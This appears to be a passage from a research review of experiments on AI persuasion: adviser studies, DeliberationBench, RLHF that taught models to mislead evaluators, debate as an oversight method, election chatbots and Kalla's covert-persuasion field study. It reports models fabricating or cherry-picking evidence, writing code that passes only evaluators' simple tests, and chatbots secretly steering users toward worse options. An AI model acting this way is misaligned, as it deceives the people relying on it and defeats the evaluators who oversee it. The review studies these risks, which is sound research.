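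GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first two experiments. On the last question, which the participant had been unsure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right. In the first experiment, it persuaded people 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On the opening question, which participants had been very confident about, the model persuaded those it disagreed with 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones.

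When confident people discuss their answer, those who are right often have good reasons that hold up, and those who are wrong may notice a flaw in their reasoning. People who are guessing have nothing to check an argument against, so a wrong explanation can sound as good to them as a right one.

A third experiment suggests that the advantage comes from the argument and not just from how plausible the answer looks. When participants got no feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded them of 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones in conversation. When it stated an answer without giving reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. However, each adviser in this comparison was either always right or always wrong, so its earlier answers may have affected how much people trusted it.

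In the fourth experiment, the adviser was GPT-5 or another participant, and people had been confident about the last question. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for falsehoods, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. This might mean models are better than people at making a false answer sound right, but the difference between GPT-5's 15-point drop and the human advisers' 32-point drop could be due to chance.

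Human advisers were about as persuasive when arguing against their own original answer (48%) as when defending it (50%). They were most persuasive when arguing for the true answer to a question they had got wrong a few minutes earlier. Perhaps having to defend the answer made them work out why it was right. If so, a persuader could gain understanding while persuading, but the groups were too small to rely on.

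### Conversations without a persuasive aim

Political questions rarely have an agreed right answer, so researchers need another standard for judging whether a change of opinion is an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that standard. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

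Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners and had no position to argue for. The more support a proposal had gained in the polls, the more it tended to gain after the conversations. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such relationship. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

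This is mildly encouraging evidence that ordinary conversations with a model move people in the same direction as informed discussion would. But deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

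A deliberative poll is also a weak substitute for the truth. Its organisers choose the briefing material, and a well-informed model might be right to move people in the opposite direction from the poll. Over half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, which is an unusual subject for judging a chatbot's influence. Both groups may also have moved in the same direction because they heard the same well-known arguments, which a model could repeat without understanding.

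### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is post-training that rewards replies human raters approve of. It should make models more accurate, since raters usually prefer right answers, but a model can also gain approval by making wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could happen without anyone intending it.

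"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Experienced evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely increased how often the models' work was correct.

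To see where the extra approval went, let c be the share of outputs that are correct, A the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and F the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then:

approval = cA + (1 − c)F

error = c(1 − A) + (1 − c)F

The approval rate minus the evaluators' error rate is c(2A − 1), where c is the share of programs that work and A is the share of working programs that evaluators approve. This difference does not depend on F, the share of non-working programs they approve. On the programming task, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so the difference barely changed. Since c was also nearly constant, A must have been too. Almost all the additional approvals therefore went to programs that did not work.

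The question-answering model had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to make consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. It had also learned to pass the few simple tests evaluators tend to try, because Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. Both models became more persuasive without becoming better at the task, which is good evidence that training can improve one without the other. However, they are far weaker than current models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits.

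People may keep trusting a misleading model unless they learn that its earlier answers were wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser argued on the last question against a correct answer that the participant had been about 95% sure of. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each of the four earlier questions, 67% gave in to an adviser that had always been right and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

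The quiz takers did become harder to mislead with practice, perhaps because they already knew more of the answers and so had more chances to catch a mistake. Raters who judge answers beyond their knowledge are more like Jones and colleagues' participants who got no feedback. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

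### Debate before a judge

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The idea rests on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges got right.

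| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having each model write several arguments and selecting the one most likely to persuade a judge. They gave every debater one Elo rating for arguing for right answers and another for wrong ones. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge should be right half the time if the model's two ratings are equal, and about 76% of the time if its rating for right answers is 200 points higher. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a bigger gap in favour of right answers, so greater persuasiveness helped the judge choose correctly. But with a single adviser, the same kind of selection improved the case for wrong answers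 more than the case for right ones, and the judge, here a language model, became less accurate.

Whether models persuade better when they argue for the truth depends on whether someone present can expose a bad argument. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, a tool marked which quotations really came from the story, and they warn that without it a debater could make up a different plot. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages. Winning thus depended partly on knowing which evidence mattered, which is closer to understanding than sounding confident is.

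There is also some evidence that models argue less effectively against their own leanings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already favoured. But in direct comparisons, their arguments for the opposite positions tended to be rated higher for quality. This is another case in which the ratings of arguments didn't match how persuasive they were.

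Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 judges, 34 held mainstream views about the disease and 34 were sceptical of those views. They marked each claim true or false before and after hearing either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or advice from a single copy, all of which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

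The single adviser was more persuasive when it was right. It changed the judge's answer 75% of the time when it was right and the judge had started out wrong, compared with 51% of the time when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. But the adviser was right only half the time, and the judge's gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

Debate helped mainly because judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical judges were also more accurate after debates (69.0%) than after sessions with a single adviser (64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

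Debate also gave judges a better sense of how reliable their answers were. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After hearing from a single persuasive model, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had said 50% for every answer.

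Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges. Those results cannot show whether debate helps people judge such claims, since people and models can respond to debate differently. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgments through debate while weaker models did not. Both debaters in that experiment wrote each round's argument at the same time, because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second, which would help that debater even when they were wrong.

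## Whether the effects appear in everyday use

Almost all the belief changes described so far happened in people paid to talk to a model or read its arguments, and researchers usually measured the changes within minutes. Outside a study, a brief change of opinion matters much less than a lasting one, and people also have to encounter an argument before it can affect them.

### How long the changes last

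Some of the most durable changes came from conversations about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments in which 2,190 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory of their own choosing with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations lowered belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was about as large two months later.

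Most of the effect on political opinions has faded with time. In one of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the later comparison with debaters, about 15% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months.

These figures suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, would remain after five months. The actual share was much larger, so part of the change seems to last. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues.

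Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because they often depend on a particular factual claim. Someone who doubts the official account of 9/11 because jet fuel cannot melt steel may learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, and few people will later tell him otherwise. But someone a chatbot has persuaded to support a tax rise will keep hearing the case against it from newspapers, politicians and friends.

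The kind of argument may also affect how long persuasion lasts. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes conversations in which a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued for free trade or a legal market in kidneys. Most of the attitude changes lasted a week, but only arguments told as stories still had an effect seven and eighteen weeks after the conversation. The study tested four kinds of argument at several follow-ups, so one lasting effect could easily be due to chance.

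### Voters in three countries

Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions of kidney markets. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots campaign for real candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). In the American experiment, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, participants rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. A chatbot given this explanation then argued for about six minutes in favor of one of the candidates, chosen at random.

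| Conversation | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters with a pro-Harris chatbot | about 2,300 in the whole American experiment | 3.9 |
| Harris supporters with a pro-Trump chatbot | as above | just over 2 |
| Canadian election | about 1,500 | about 10 |
| Polish election | about 2,100 | about 10 |
| Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics | 500 | 10 to 14 |

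Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional campaign adverts. About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, which would be roughly 1.3 points for the Trump supporters if the same share applies to them. The larger shift on psychedelics fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on topics they have thought about less. So does a finding reported in Scientific American that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable.

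In the referee reports that *Nature* published, one referee pointed out that people who spend several minutes talking to a chatbot on a survey website may be unusually open to its arguments, whereas voters in a real campaign are distracted or cynical. The referee also questioned whether a shift of 2 or 3 points would affect an election in which many other messages compete for attention, and noted that the researchers had not measured turnout or donations.

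Another referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale and how many had left early. The first question matters because a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 will vote the same way as before.

The published work addresses some of the other criticisms. A referee had complained that the research focused on the United States, and the experiments in Canada and Poland produced larger effects. The referee had also asked for experimental evidence about which strategies work. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasiveness when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. But none of this shows what would happen if nobody paid voters to have the conversation.

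### Eight weeks with a chatbot

A field experiment by the Yale political scientist Joshua Kalla came much closer to everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion.** For eight weeks, participants used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
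- **Ordinary use.** Participants used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Overt persuasion.** Participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Kalla reports the changes in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n )

Here xᵢ is one person's answer, x̄ is the average answer and n is the number of people. Suppose five people rate a policy at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The average is 50, the squared distances from it add up to 2,000, and the standard deviation is √(2,000/5) = 20 points. Expressing an effect in standard deviations, as Hedges' g does, puts it on a common scale.

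Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, nearly 11 times as much. On a question about the policy with only two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the groups were equal in size and people's first and last answers correlated at 0.8, the standard error of the stealth effect would be about 0.6 × √(2/1,053) = 0.026. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09. On these assumptions, stealth persuasion may have had no effect, and any effect it had was almost certainly less than a quarter of the overt conversation's.

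### How often the topic came up

The chatbot in the stealth group could argue only when the conversation reached the policy. People who ask a chatbot for recipes, help with spreadsheets and ideas for a holiday may go weeks without mentioning, say, import tariffs. The average effect is therefore the product of two quantities:

average effect = share of users who discussed the topic × average effect on those users

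An average of 0.034 is compatible with very different combinations of the two.

| Share of users who discussed the topic | Effect on those users, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

If the policy came up in conversations with only about 9% of users, the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, and its covert arguments could have been as effective as the overt conversation for the people who encountered them. If the policy came up in conversations with every user, the covert arguments were only about a tenth as effective.

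The effect of the overt conversation also had less time to fade, because the conversation took place after the period of ordinary use. An argument from the second week of stealth persuasion had well over a month to wear off. This probably explains only part of the gap. If an effect of 0.36 fell by 60%, about 0.14 would remain, four times the stealth result. Participants can also guess the aim of an overtly persuasive conversation more easily, which may inflate its measured effect.

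It is less likely that the arguments failed because their aim was hidden. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.66 points out of 100, so hiding the aim should, if anything, have made each conversation more persuasive. Only 79.1% of the people who were told remembered the notice, and 1.4% of a comparison group falsely remembered one. If the notice affected only people who noticed it, the reduction among them was 6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014), or about 8.6 points.

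Covert steering can also work very well when people ask a chatbot for advice on a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult a chatbot about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each choice had one best option and three worse ones. Chatbots secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the share of people who preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of participants still called these chatbots helpful.

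Those results show that secrecy does not in itself prevent persuasion, which makes it more plausible that a lack of opportunity limited the chatbot's effect in the field experiment. Few people have firm views about a fitness tracker they have just heard of, though, so covert political arguments may not work equally well.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for one policy to come up, but less secure for other kinds of influence. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and hears that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A chatbot could make such remarks in almost any conversation, though they would probably not change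 many votes.

Even a small average effect could matter at scale. If a chatbot with 100 million users in one country changed the position of 1% of them on a policy, that would be a million people. But the true effect in the experiment may have been zero, and a company that tried to sway users this way would be running a secret campaign that employees or outside researchers could expose.

### Getting voters to reply

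Political scientists have long distinguished hearing a message from being convinced by it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) follow the political scientist John Zaller in calling these the "receive" and "accept" steps. They compared the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by standard campaign methods, using two survey experiments and an exercise that simulated a real campaign.

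A chatbot costs an estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that chatbots and traditional methods were about equally persuasive and that traditional methods currently scale better. The chatbot's lower cost is of limited use if a campaign can't find enough voters willing to talk to it.

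American campaigns, including that of the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, tried such conversations in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that exchange text messages with voters, using material the campaign has approved. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

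*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its messages, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted a million people, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay that long. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points, as participants did in Canada and Poland, the average shift among all the targeted voters would be 0.17 points.

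### The dispute over missing effects

In a post published two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli accepts that models are more persuasive than experts in experiments, but he sees no sign of comparable persuasion in elections or on social media. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible.

One of his examples is AI-generated adverts, on which campaigns spent at least $187 million. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. He also reasons that if persuasion late in the campaign had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

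The election results are poor evidence about persuasive conversations, because an advert made with AI cannot answer a viewer's objections. Republicans might have lost by even more without the adverts, and polls taken after people had seen them would already include any effect. The result makes an enormous effect hard to believe, but nobody can tell from one national result whether the adverts gained or lost the party a point.

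OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns, from 2024, covered five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operators clearly failed to find an audience, but they were using models that are now old, and OpenAI could report only on operations it had caught. A more successful campaign might also be better at avoiding detection.

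Sceptics fairly reply that if every failure to find persuasion shows only how well it is hidden, no evidence could count against the claim that it is widespread. The failure to find effects is therefore some evidence against very large ones, particularly from public campaigns that opponents and journalists watched closely.

Tadepalli thinks experiments are persuasion in "easy mode" because participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the model as trustworthy. Simon likewise considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them, and expects such bottlenecks to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, researchers who had found that ChatGPT could shift even strongly held beliefs thought it too optimistic to expect one conversation to change the minds of people they knew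 who clung to false beliefs.

Attention is less of an obstacle when voters start the conversation, because a voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates has already given it the attention that a campaign text rarely gets. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that campaigns are trying to shape what chatbots say when voters ask about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, believes candidates have far more control over these answers than they realise. Haines has an interest in making this claim, since Haines's team built a product for influencing chatbots' answers.

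Others expect the bottleneck to disappear as people rely more on AI. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that future systems could influence someone's allies and social media as well as the person directly, and that avoiding these systems might be impossible. A comment in the same discussion, *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?*, suggests that a system might not need to be very persuasive. It could gain trust by being useful in many areas and then control much of the information that people see. The comment also quotes a reply that politicians already depend on human advisers who aren't fully trustworthy, and that democracies have survived this.

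An eight-week experiment on one policy cannot show how years of relying on a trusted assistant would affect people. But influencing people through trust and control of information would take a different ability from the one the debate experiments measured. A newspaper owner, for example, can sway readers by choosing which stories to print, without being good at arguing with them.

### Reach and conversational skill

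Low reach is weak evidence about how well a model persuades. If a voter deletes a text without reading it, the quality of the arguments the model would have sent makes no difference. The 1.7% response rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many voters reply to similar texts from human volunteers. If volunteers get the same rate, the problem is that people ignore campaign texts in general.

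Failure to use an opportunity is more informative. A good canvasser persuades people partly by choosing how to begin. She can naturally bring up tariffs with someone who complains about the price of coffee, but not with someone who wants help with a funeral speech. To tell the difference, she needs some idea of what the other person is thinking about and how they would react to a change of subject. A model that kept annoying its users by bringing up tariffs at bad moments would show a weakness in planning theory of mind, much as o3 did in MindGames when it disclosed facts before asking what the target wanted.

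Kalla's experiment did not test this skill directly, because the chatbot waited for the topic to arise. A modified version could have the chatbot raise a policy five times in eight weeks with participants who had agreed to receive persuasive messages at unannounced times. The model would choose the moments for half of the participants, and a computer would choose them at random from the same sorts of conversation for the rest. Everyone would have the same number of exposures, so reach could not explain a difference in belief change.

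If arguments worked much better at moments the language model chose than at random ones, that would be evidence that it had used a model of the listener to time them, especially if the advantage held for topics with no obvious keyword to signal an opening. If they worked no better, there would be no such evidence. A group in which people read the same conversations and picked the moments would show whether humans can do the task.
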